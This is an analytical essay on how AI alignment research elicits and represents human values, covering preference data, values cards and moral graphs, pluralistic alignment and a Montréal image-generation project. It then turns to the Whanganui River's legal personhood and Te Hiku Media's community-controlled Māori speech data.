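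"Lessons from Environmental Valuation for Eliciting and Representing Human Values in AI" started from four highly cited papers, including the ones that established reinforcement learning from human feedback. A search for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them found 576. The research team ranked these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, usually by choosing between two options or "not applicable".

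| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Name no group whose values the AI should follow | 91% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% |
| Describe values in their social setting | 3% |

Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated AI responses, and it was usually under 100. Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out. The two figures can't both be right, because if 29 papers gave the number, at most 69% can have left it out. Some papers used language models or simulated users instead of people, often on the grounds that people are slow, expensive or unreliable judges of their own preferences.

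The sample makes preferences look somewhat more dominant than they are, because a search that starts from papers on learning from human feedback will mostly find similar papers, and ranking by citations favours older work. The answers are also less reliable than the percentages make them look. The two readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, but only 54% of the time on whether it assumes one kind of value or several, so a count of pluralist papers would be unreliable. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, compared with the 67% expected by chance if each reader answered "no" 79% of the time. The finding that few papers define values is still believable, because the team added that question only after noticing the lack of definitions in a first reading.

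The sample ends in 2024, and research on values that differ between people has grown since. Smart and colleagues call this a "pluralist turn" but think the newer work is still rooted in economics. The proposals below partly support their view.

### Interviews instead of ratings

Developers who don't want to rely on preferences can write principles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, or start from the system's job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends standards that suit each system's social role and are agreed on by the people it affects. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. The paper accepts training on preferences for narrow tasks, where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

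A third approach is to ask people about their values in more depth. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

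The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks about the weapons carried by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices the participant had made, or about somebody they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a *values card*, a title with a short list of things to attend to. Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a card. The format separates values that share a name. For example, one kind of honesty means attending to the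 limits of the evidence, and another means attending to how the listener might misunderstand.

In the second step, participants judged which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one card's value to another's in a particular situation, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C benefits from both judgements.

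People liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. Shown where their value had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair, and about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Even though the subjects were divisive, the graph contained only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. There was also a hint, from one value on one question, that the process can find expertise. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top as votes came in when the researchers used PageRank, but slipped slightly when they simply counted votes.

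The agreement is hard to interpret because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and readers of a well-written story like that will tend to say the person grew wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write a story in each direction for every pair of values and see whether participants still agreed on the order. The Alaska interviewers did something similar when they read out reasons to vote against the plan.

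The interviews also remove some of what people came to say. One participant began with "Abortion is murder", and others who started from a similar position ended with cards about helping the girl find trusted mentors or connect the choice to her faith. Those are real concerns, but a card about mentors leaves out the belief that abortion is wrong. Analysts lose similar information when they delete a protest response. However, people whose first message sounded ideological were just as likely as others to feel that their card expressed what they cared about.

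At the time of the study, nobody had yet trained a model on a moral graph.

### Thick models of value

The moral graph became the main example in a broader programme. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for *thick models of value*, which would record a value together with its reasons, its social meaning and its links to other values. They argue that preferences record too little of this. Preference data look the same whether a person puts career before family out of ambition or under pressure from others. They add that written principles leave a model too much room for interpretation, since "be helpful" doesn't settle whether it should answer a student's take-home exam.

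Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to decide what counts as a value. A value might have to fit a certain form, such as a values card, or come from a practice that a community actually follows. It might have to hold up from many points of view, as honesty does, or improve on earlier values, for instance by explaining when honesty should give way to tact. They compare such rules to a grammar, which restricts how people put sentences together but not what they say.

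The comparison is slightly too favorable, because a rule that excludes whatever is merely instrumental also affects the content. A family that nets salmon because it is cheaper than buying it would have nothing to put on a card, yet cheap food is a good reason to care about a river.

Edelman and colleagues describe their own programme as "still mostly theoretical". They suggest, for example, that an assistant could find out whether a user who asks about health wants vitality or simply a longer life. The three researchers who wrote the moral graph study are all core contributors to the 2025 paper, so that paper's praise for the graph is not independent support.

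### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Most work on *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, leaves open what a value is and focuses on what the model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible responses. Suppose 60% of the people in a valley want to remove an old dam, 30% want to keep it, and 10% think the community that holds the river sacred should decide.

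| Kind of pluralism | What the model does when asked about the dam | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one reply | Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues from whichever position the user specifies | It may turn a group into a stereotype |
| Distributional | Gives the three answers in about 60%, 30% and 10% of its replies | Someone has to choose the population, and harmful views appear in proportion too |

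The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. It suits advice, and the second suits personal assistants. The third, distributional pluralism, suits simulated surveys but would work poorly for advice, because a user who asked about the dam once would hear only one opinion. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching the spread of human opinion.

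By 2026 researchers had turned all three into working methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models tailored to individuals or groups, and tests that compare models' answers with opinion polls. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives, where earlier work had combined several models. Steering is hard to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how faithfully models follow an organisation's policy when they make decisions. In one area of work, models that differed widely in faithfulness were about equally accurate, so checking only their decisions would have missed the difference.

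None of the three kinds can represent the view of the tenth person in the valley very well. A model can include the view that the river's community should decide, but only as one opinion among three, and the tenth person's claim was that the other opinions shouldn't count equally.

### From 634 concepts to one winner

A project in Montréal shows in unusual detail what happens to people's values when researchers use them to train a model. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set out to teach an image generator what makes a public space inclusive. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations, including disability, women's and immigrant groups.

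| Stage | What the record contained | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on photographs of real places | 634 concepts | |
| Merging and grouping | 35 criteria | Differences in wording and emphasis |
| Ranking by participants | 6 criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity | Lower-ranked criteria |
| Rating by 18 people | 37,710 usable comparisons of two images, each on up to three criteria | Most reasons |
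| Training | 35,510 pairs, each with one winner | Strength of preference, neutral answers and conflicts between criteria |

Raters moved a slider towards the better image on each criterion. They saw only three criteria at a time because six had proved too tiring in trials. The training method needed a single winner for each pair, so the team took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose a wheelchair user prefers the left image for accessibility by 0.9, on a scale that ends at 1, and the right one for comfort and invitingness by 0.1 each. The right image wins by two criteria to one, and the model learns to produce more images like it, even though an average of the three scores would have favoured the left.

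The training helped somewhat. When participants later compared images from the trained and original models, they preferred the trained model's in 700 cases, the original's in 300, and neither in about 1,100. (The first publication gives a total of 2,200, but *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) gives 2,100, which matches the counts.) The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating but was unreliable with ramps and multilingual signs. When asked for a shopping mall with ramps, a version trained only on the accessibility ratings added stairs.

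Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity. A rater might answer neutrally because two images look alike, or because one is better in one way and worse in another. Some participants also said that symbolic features were hard to see. *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats neutrality as a possible sign of ambiguity or conflict between values, and says the project kept neutral answers for analysis. The project did not use them in training, however, and raters had been warned in their instructions that middle positions provide "no distinct preference data".

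### When simplification becomes flattening

Rashid Mushkani, who led the Montréal project, has since used it as an example of a problem that Mushkani calls *ontological flattening*. An ontology here is a system's built-in assumptions about what exists and what can be measured. Flattening happens when somebody decides that "safety" is one thing and that a picture can show it. This is separate from the loss that occurs later, when a weighted sum hides a compromise.

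The term applies only if four conditions hold:

- The concept is contested or depends on its setting.
- The system fixes it as a category, a measure or a rule for combining answers.
- Disagreement and uncertainty disappear or count as noise.
- The people affected have no real way to challenge or change the result.

Every model has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this if the simplification is limited in scope, the reasons for it are documented, known alternatives and dissent stay on record, and the people affected can demand a revision or appeal. The Montréal project meets these standards fairly well. Residents supplied the concepts and ranked the criteria, and the published data include the slider scores. Its use of a majority vote meets them less well, and it is unclear whether residents can still change the categories. Possible remedies include a separate score for each criterion and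 a model that also learns how often people are neutral.

The fourth condition is the most useful part of the idea because it concerns people's rights rather than the size of the dataset. A project could collect a million ratings from every neighbourhood and still fail to meet it. But Mushkani chose the cases, all from urban planning, and nobody has shown that auditing a system this way improves it.

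### A river on a values card

Suppose someone who regards a river as kin takes part in each of these exercises. When comparing two replies, that person may pick the one that describes the river with respect, and the data will show a preference for that reply. A written principle could state that the river is a relative, but not how the model should answer a farmer who asks about irrigation.

A values card would come closest. It could list things for a model to attend to, such as signs that the river is unwell or ways of repaying what it has given. But Klingefjord and colleagues want cards that apply widely, and were pleased that participants approved cards from other situations as often as cards from their own (both about 38% of the time). That generality is a loss for a relational value, because a card that suits every river equally no longer explains why another river couldn't replace this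 one. Strangers would then vote on whether treating a river as kin is wiser than managing it well.

The Montréal ratings were even less able to capture such a tie, because the images showed places that don't exist and no rater could have a history with them. The team also told raters to judge only the space and ignore any people or animals in it, although its own definition of safety mentions an "active presence". Someone who loves a square because friends gather there would have had to ignore that reason.

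Words can describe a relational value reasonably well, and that may be enough for a model that only has to discuss the river accurately. But none of these formats records who has the right to speak for the relationship, so a developer would have to settle that outside the data.

### The case for simple data

Richer records are harder to check. Repeated comparisons can expose unreliable ratings, but it is much less clear how to test a values card. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, nobody can easily tell a person's own views from suggestions the person accepted. That warning also applies to their own interviews. Even trained readers struggle to apply the richer concepts. The researchers who reviewed the 94 papers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

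It is disputed whether comparisons or values cards are easier to manipulate. A single comparison among thousands has little influence, whereas a persuasive story may sway everyone who reads it, and whoever controls the interviewing model influences every card. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to manipulate, because somebody could bribe raters or influence them through politics, and nobody can trace one comparison's effect on a finished model. They argue that a values card can be traced to a particular interview and is hard to fake because it draws on choices the person has actually made. Their point about tracing is a good one, but their point about faking is weaker now that language models can invent a convincing life story in seconds. The study also tested only sincere participants with strong opinions.

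Simple data are probably the better choice where people agree on what they are judging, such as which of two summaries is clearer. Where they disagree about that, developers can still collect simple ratings, provided they keep the separate criteria, the neutral answers and any comments. Anyone who dislikes the majority vote in Montréal can train a different model on the slider scores, but nobody could reconstruct the 634 concepts from the six criteria.

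## Indigenous knowledge and authority: the Whanganui River and Māori language technology

An accurate record that some people regard a river as kin does not tell a developer who may speak for the river or who has to listen. New Zealand's Parliament answered part of this question for the Whanganui River in March 2017 by passing the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which made the river a legal person and set out how people are chosen to act for it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of the country, faces a similar question about recordings of the Māori language and the AI systems trained on them.

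### A claim to a river, argued as a claim to land

An *iwi* is a Māori people or tribe, made up of smaller kin groups called *hapū*. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and Whanganui Iwi have maintained ever since that they never willingly gave up their rights in the river. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed their eel and lamprey weirs to let steamboats through, and courts convicted some of the people who tried to protect them. A 1903 law declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later the government diverted the river's headwaters into a hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi. The 2017 Act records all of this, along with the Crown's apology.

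The iwi fought for the river in a series of courts and before a royal commission from 1938 to 1962. They regarded the river as an indivisible whole, but English law allowed them to claim only the riverbed, an early case of what Mushkani calls ontological flattening. Several findings confirmed that they had held the bed in 1840, but the litigation ended without returning it.

In 1999 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, concluded that what the iwi had possessed could be equated with ownership of the river. *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa* (Ireland, 2021) recounts this finding and notes that the later settlement did not give the iwi the water. The negotiators agreed on legal personhood instead. A planning consultant told Ireland that, as the chair of the iwi's trust explained it, a legal person was the nearest idea that non-Māori New Zealanders could understand.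 Legal personhood, the phrase that made the river famous abroad, was therefore partly a way of translating the iwi's idea for outsiders.

Parliament also wrote four values into the Act, under the name Tupua te Kawa:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
- It flows from the mountains to the sea as a single living whole.
- "I am the River and the River is me": the iwi and hapū have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility to it.
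- Small and large streams form one river, and its many communities work together for its health.

The drafters called these "intrinsic values", but not all of them concern the river's worth in itself. The first is partly about what the river provides, and the third is an unusually clear legal statement of relational value.

### Who speaks for the river

An office called Te Pou Tupua acts for the river. Two people hold it, one nominated by the iwi with interests in the river and the other by a government minister. Both must act in the river's interests, whoever nominated them. Two other bodies work alongside them.

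| Body | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Te Pou Tupua | Two people, one nominated by iwi and one by the Crown | Speak for the river, look after its land and administer its fund |
| Te Karewao | Three people, from the Whanganui trust, the other iwi and the local councils | Advise Te Pou Tupua |
| Te Kōpuka | Up to 17 people, of whom iwi appoint up to six | Write a strategy for the river's health and monitor it |

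The remaining seats on Te Kōpuka go to councils, the conservation department, anglers and hunters, a power company, and representatives of environmental groups, tourism, recreation, and farming or other primary industries. Whanganui Iwi are also not the only Māori on the river. In the parliamentary commentary on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the role of the Maniapoto people upstream was expected to become clear only after they reached their own settlement.

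The river now owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and nobody may sell them. Someone who wants to build a jetty there may need Te Pou Tupua's consent. But the river doesn't own its water, and a company that wants to take, dam or divert the water, or discharge into it, does not need that consent. A council may decide that Te Pou Tupua is an affected party, which guarantees it a hearing but gives it no veto. Existing permits remained in force, and park authorities kept their powers over the parts of the bed that lie in a national park.

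Officials also have new duties. When they make decisions that affect the river, they must "recognise and provide for" its status and values under some laws, and have "particular regard" to them under others. They may treat the values as decisive, but they don't have to. They must explain in writing how they met the duty.

The Act allocates authority and duties but does not measure the river's value. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists the settlement's payments as $80 million in redress, a $30 million fund for the river's health and $1 million to set up the legal framework. The $80 million is redress for what the Crown did, and nobody arrived at it by asking what people would pay for the river. A planner can learn from the Act whom to involve and what to consider, but will find no figure to compare with the profits of a dam. The Act is weaker in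 one respect than the procedure at Niyamgiri, where the ministry had to base its decision on what the villages said.

### What has changed since 2017

Ireland interviewed seven people whose work affects the river: two tour operators, a farm consultant, a conservation official, two planning consultants and a council planner. The clearest change was that people now talk to the iwi and hapū earlier. The conservation department had to install a peg in the river to mark the limit for a type of fishing. In the past it would have checked with the council, but now its staff wouldn't put the peg in before speaking to the iwi's trust. The planning consultants had begun to approach hapū before designing a project instead of asking for their reaction at the end.

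Little had changed for the tour operators and the farm consultant. They said they already cared for the river, and no new regulation required them to act differently. One operator pointed out that people who buy a tour business often take over its permit without speaking to the communities on the river. The council planner was sympathetic to the four values but unsure how to apply them, because officials are used to a set method and "people feel lost" without one. Seven interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ireland also did the research only four years after the Act, before the river's strategy existed.

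The strategy took another two years. RNZ's *'This is a reform'* describes its launch in September 2023, with government investment still to be secured. Te Ao Māori News' *Whanganui River iwi take next steps to restore Te Awa Tupua* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the iwi's trust was working with Australian scientists on a restoration plan, and that the next step was a full action plan.

The port project at the river's mouth is a more ambitious use of the Act. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New Zealand river's personhood status offers hope to Māori*, the iwi's negotiator Gerrard Albert recalls that the tribe used to have to argue for the river again with each new set of councillors and politicians. Now the tribe is leading a rebuild of the wharves, which will cost about NZ$50 million, and the district council has said that the river's values will guide every decision. According to the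 online magazine Resilience, everyone who works on the project attends an induction on the values. Planners normally try to avoid, remedy or mitigate damage, but the port project is supposed to help restore the river's abundance.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The Office of the Auditor-General's *How public organisations are fulfilling Treaty settlements* (2025) counts about 12,000 commitments under about 80 settlements, spread over some 150 organisations. RNZ's *Watchdog warns of reputational damage from failure to meet Treaty settlement obligations* (2025) reports that many of these organisations neither plan properly for their commitments nor check whether they are meeting them. The audit covered all of New Zealand's Treaty settlements, not the Whanganui's specifically, but iwi have made a related complaint to the regional council that manages the river's water. In Horizons Regional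 Council's *Te Ao Maori chapter iwi insights* (2025), iwi in the region ask the council to share power and to move "from consultation to co-design".

Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, argues that such complaints follow from the Act itself, which lets Māori take part but leaves the power to decide with the state. In Simon's view, the state accepts Māori ideas as a guide to environmental care but not as a source of law. Simon also considers it significant that a river with its own standing can act only through human representatives, one of whom the Crown nominates.

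The provisions on water support much of this. The iwi's deepest grievance in recent decades was the diversion of the headwaters, and the Act would not have allowed Te Pou Tupua to refuse it. The objection to human representatives is less convincing, since a river needs somebody to speak for it under any legal system, including a Māori one. The choice of who appoints them matters more. Albert's account also suggests that a duty to listen has practical effects even without a veto. A fuller answer may come from Raffaele Sindoni, a Yale doctoral student who spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, from hapū leaders to farmers and foresters. The University of Auckland's *What happens after a river becomes a legal person?* (2026) describes the research, but Sindoni has not yet published the findings.

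### Knowledge separated from its holders

Environmental scientists also seek Indigenous peoples' knowledge, and they have often obtained it on unfair terms. The San of southern Africa have long chewed the hoodia plant to suppress hunger on hunting trips. In the 1990s a South African state research council patented the plant's active compounds and licensed them to a British company without asking the San, who found out later and in 2003 negotiated a share of any royalties.

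Knowledge can also lose its meaning when its holders share it willingly. *The Politics of TEK* (1999), by the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, describes an attempt in Canada's Yukon to combine biologists' knowledge of wild sheep with that of Kluane hunters. The biologists could use sightings, which fitted into tables and maps. The Kluane hunters held that young sheep learn from old rams, so shooting a few old rams does more damage than a headcount would show. This view had consequences for the hunting rules, but the biologists had much more trouble using it because it didn't fit into their tables.

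Sometimes scientists accept Indigenous knowledge only once they have confirmed it. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission banned the hunting of Alaska's bowhead whales because scientists who counted them from the edge of the ice believed few were left. Iñupiat whalers replied that many whales travel under the ice, out of sight, and underwater microphones later proved them right. Indigenous knowledge is reliable, and people cite this case as proof. But a test like this leaves out knowledge that microphones cannot confirm, such as what the whalers knew about how a hunter should treat a whale.

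### Evidence side by side

In *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (2014), the ecologist Maria Tengö and colleagues proposed a different procedure, the *multiple evidence base*. Indigenous experts and scientists first agree on the question. Each group then gathers what it knows and checks it by its own standards, so that experienced hunters assess a hunter's account and biologists assess a survey. The groups then set their evidence side by side, without either first having to validate the other's, and discuss where the two bodies of evidence agree, where they conflict and where one fills a gap in the other.

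Applied to the Yukon sheep, this would put the sightings and the survey in separate columns and keep the role of the old rams in the record as a claim that Kluane experts had checked. Biologists could still disagree with the claim, but they could not drop it just because it had no number.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that classified nature's values, works in a similar way. Its member governments adopted its *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017), which covers every stage of an assessment. According to SwedBio, a Swedish development programme, Indigenous peoples and local communities help decide what the assessment should cover, experts evaluate their knowledge together with the science, and the communities then get help using the results. IPBES held dialogue workshops for its assessment of nature's values. According to its report on the first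 workshop, participants suggested acknowledging how much Indigenous world-views differ and distinguishing Indigenous peoples from local communities.

Under IPBES's (2022) technical guidance, authors also have to respect *free, prior and informed consent*. Imperial College London's *The rights of Indigenous Peoples and local communities in Global Biodiversity Negotiations* explains that nobody may coerce the community. The community must have enough time beforehand to decide in its own way, know what the project is and what it might do, and be able to say no.

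This standard is hard to apply to an assessment, because most of the material comes from existing publications. For example, an elder who explained a ceremony to an anthropologist in 1970 did not, by doing so, agree to its use in a United Nations report. In a statement to IPBES, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IIFBES) asked more broadly which standards of consent IPBES meant and whether Indigenous peoples had helped develop them. It also warned that many authors were far from understanding the customary laws involved.

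### When the evidence conflicts

Officials who place evidence side by side still have to decide what to do when it conflicts. In 2005 the Canadian territory of Nunavut raised the hunting quota for polar bears in western Hudson Bay from 47 to 56, because Inuit hunters were seeing more bears. Biologists, however, estimated that the population had fallen from about 1,200 in 1987 to about 935 in 2004. They suggested that people were seeing more bears because the sea ice was melting earlier, driving hungry bears ashore and towards the villages. Many Inuit did not accept this explanation.

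A discussion between the two groups could bring out that kind of explanation, which would be better than dismissing the hunters. But the government still had to set one quota. Tengö and colleagues can reply that their method is meant to improve what decision-makers know, and that somebody with authority must still decide. That seems right, but it means the method can't make up for a lack of authority, because a ministry that sets the quota can read both columns and follow only one.

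Communities disagree internally too. Other Jawoyn recognised the authority of the custodians at Coronation Hill, but outsiders often can't tell who has such authority. BES-Net (2024), a United Nations network that supports national assessments, advises that environmental knowledge may differ between men and women and between older and younger people. It suggests giving men and women their own spaces to share what they know. Separate spaces help researchers hear from more people but don't settle whose account to follow. According to Imperial College London's account, delegates at IPBES's twelfth plenary were still debating who counts. On the Whanganui, Ireland's planning consultants struggled even to find out whom to telephone in each hapū.

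Relying on each knowledge system to check its own evidence also assumes that the system still works. When the Crown removed the Whanganui weirs, people fished in the old ways less often and some of the knowledge was lost, as the Crown acknowledges in the Act. If an assessor finds few experts on lamprey weirs there today, the shortage is a result of that history, not evidence that the weirs never mattered.

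### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Language can also be knowledge that people pass on, and Māori have fought for theirs in some of the same institutions where they fought for the river. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal agreed that the Māori language, te reo Māori, is a *taonga* (treasure). In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a set of conference slides, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media (2022) lists the Treaty claims over the radio spectrum that followed, and notes that the claim over 4G frequencies funded Te Hiku's research on speech recognition. The river's legal status also came out of a Treaty claim.

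Te Hiku has broadcast in the far north for more than three decades. By 2025, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, it had digitised around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers. It builds its models only from material that people gave with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership.

Training a model to transcribe speech also requires recordings paired with the exact words. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori that asked people to read phrases aloud through a website. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours in ten days. They were helping a broadcaster they knew and a language they spoke or were learning, and a company without those ties would have found it hard to buy so many recordings so quickly. The American firm Lionbridge tried to buy recordings of Māori speech for about $45 an hour, and Te Hiku refused to help.

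Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku has since built a synthetic Māori voice and a pronunciation app, Rongo. It also runs Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools and keep control of their data. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, a government ministry funds Papa Reo.

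### A licence based on guardianship

An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone use a model, including companies with far more money and computing power than the people whose speech trained it. Te Hiku wrote its own licence around *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which makes the holder of the data its caretaker. The Spinoff reports that the licence forbids use for discrimination or surveillance. Kukutai (2024) describes such licences for Te Hiku's apps and the programming interface behind them. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that the licence also governs partnerships with outside organisations.

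A licence binds those who ask for permission, and OpenAI did not need to ask Te Hiku before training Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. By its count, nearly 1,400 of those hours were in Māori, more than in Te Hiku's whole archive, though software assigned the language labels and got some wrong. OpenAI did not publish a list of the recordings. In a reply linked from *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media calls Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". The objection is that a company took recordings of a language that the state had once suppressed, built a product from them and left Māori with no say in how people use it.

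A sceptic could answer that a language belongs to nobody, and that Māori speakers lose out if the most widely used AI systems handle their language badly. The second point has some force, because learners who ask a popular chatbot for help may pick up its mistakes, and better data would reduce them. But this is a reason for a company to negotiate with Te Hiku or other Māori organisations, not to take whatever data it can find. Te Hiku has built a good speech recogniser without giving up control of its data.

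The first point raises a difficulty for Te Hiku as well. As a broadcaster in the far north, it can speak for the people who entrusted recordings to it, but it can't consent on behalf of te reo Māori speakers in every iwi. Even a single recording may concern people other than its speaker. In the Spinoff article, the scholar Kevin Shedlock calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" idea (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent), because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe together. If so, a grandson who owns his recording of a family story may still have no right to license the story.

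Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has tried to deal with this for a separate Māori voice model. According to Telkom University's article, Keegan decided against releasing the model publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three iwi of Katipa, whose voice it uses, because guardianship should belong to them "rather than the university". A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, but guardianship will be worth less to the iwi if nobody pays to run the model after that.

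### Principles for data and for AI

Indigenous researchers have tried to state more generally what control should involve. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the *CARE principles*: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive of Māori speech could satisfy FAIR by letting anyone download it. To satisfy CARE, the archive's managers would also have to show that the speakers' communities benefit and can decide who uses it.

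The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Jason Edward Lewis edited after two workshops in Hawaiʻi, applies similar ideas to the design of AI. Its contributors, who came from several continents and the Pacific, decline to offer a single Indigenous view. They advise designers to start from the needs and protocols of a particular community, and to treat every computer system as a product of some culture, even if its makers consider it neutral. They also hold designers responsible for the whole chain of production, beginning with the minerals in the hardware. In one contribution, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite works out how to build a computing device by comparing each step to building a sweat lodge. On that approach, a chatbot that ran on metal from a mine like the one planned at Niyamgiri would not be ethical, even if it were respectful.

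Neither document settles who within a people holds the authority, and neither has legal force of its own. Both are easier to follow before training than afterwards. A community can withdraw a recording from an archive, but removing its influence from a model trained on thousands of recordings usually means retraining the model. Developers therefore need to get consent before training, when nobody can fully foresee what the model will do.

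### Knowing, acting and controlling

Developers who say an AI system should respect Indigenous values may have any of three aims, and a system can achieve one without the others.

| Aim | Evidence of success | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows about a people's values | Members of the community find its descriptions accurate | Permission to learn them, and any effect on its behaviour |
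| The model acts on those values | Its advice changes when the values are at stake | The people's power to correct or stop it |
| The people control the model or the data | They can refuse a use, set conditions and enforce them | Good behaviour by the model itself |

Whisper can transcribe some Māori even though Māori had no say in its training. Te Hiku's recogniser is under Māori control, but it doesn't act on anybody's values, because its job is to transcribe speech accurately whatever values the speech expresses. The most common way to make a model more pluralistic is to give it better descriptions of what people believe. This helps it represent their values, but doesn't ensure that it acts on them or give those people control over it. CARE and Te Hiku's licence mainly support Indigenous control. The Whanganui settlement requires officials to provide for the river's values, but gives the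 iwi only limited power over what the officials decide.

One case Ireland examined shows why accurate knowledge isn't enough. A government agency wanted to replace a washed-out culvert under a state highway. Its consultants visited the site with representatives of the hapū, who wanted the work done quickly, before more sediment reached the river. The consultants then assessed how the plan matched the four values and put their assessment in the application. Nothing in Ireland's account suggests they got the values wrong. But the iwi's trust insisted that only the hapū could make that assessment, and the parties looked for a way to let them make it, either outside the official process or in a statement once the work was complete.

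A language model could now produce such an assessment in seconds, in fluent Māori and English, and the trust's objection to the consultants would apply to it too. This is an inference from the case, but it suggests how a model that acted on the river's values would respond to the next applicant. It would explain the four values, point out that the assessment belongs to the hapū, and help the applicant find the right people before anyone designs the culvert. It might also have to tell the applicant that it can't identify them, because the hapū may have good reasons not to publish their contact details. If the hapū decided that they didn't want a model explaining their values at all, neither the Act nor Te Hiku's licence would give them a way to make the model's developer comply if it had never asked for permission.
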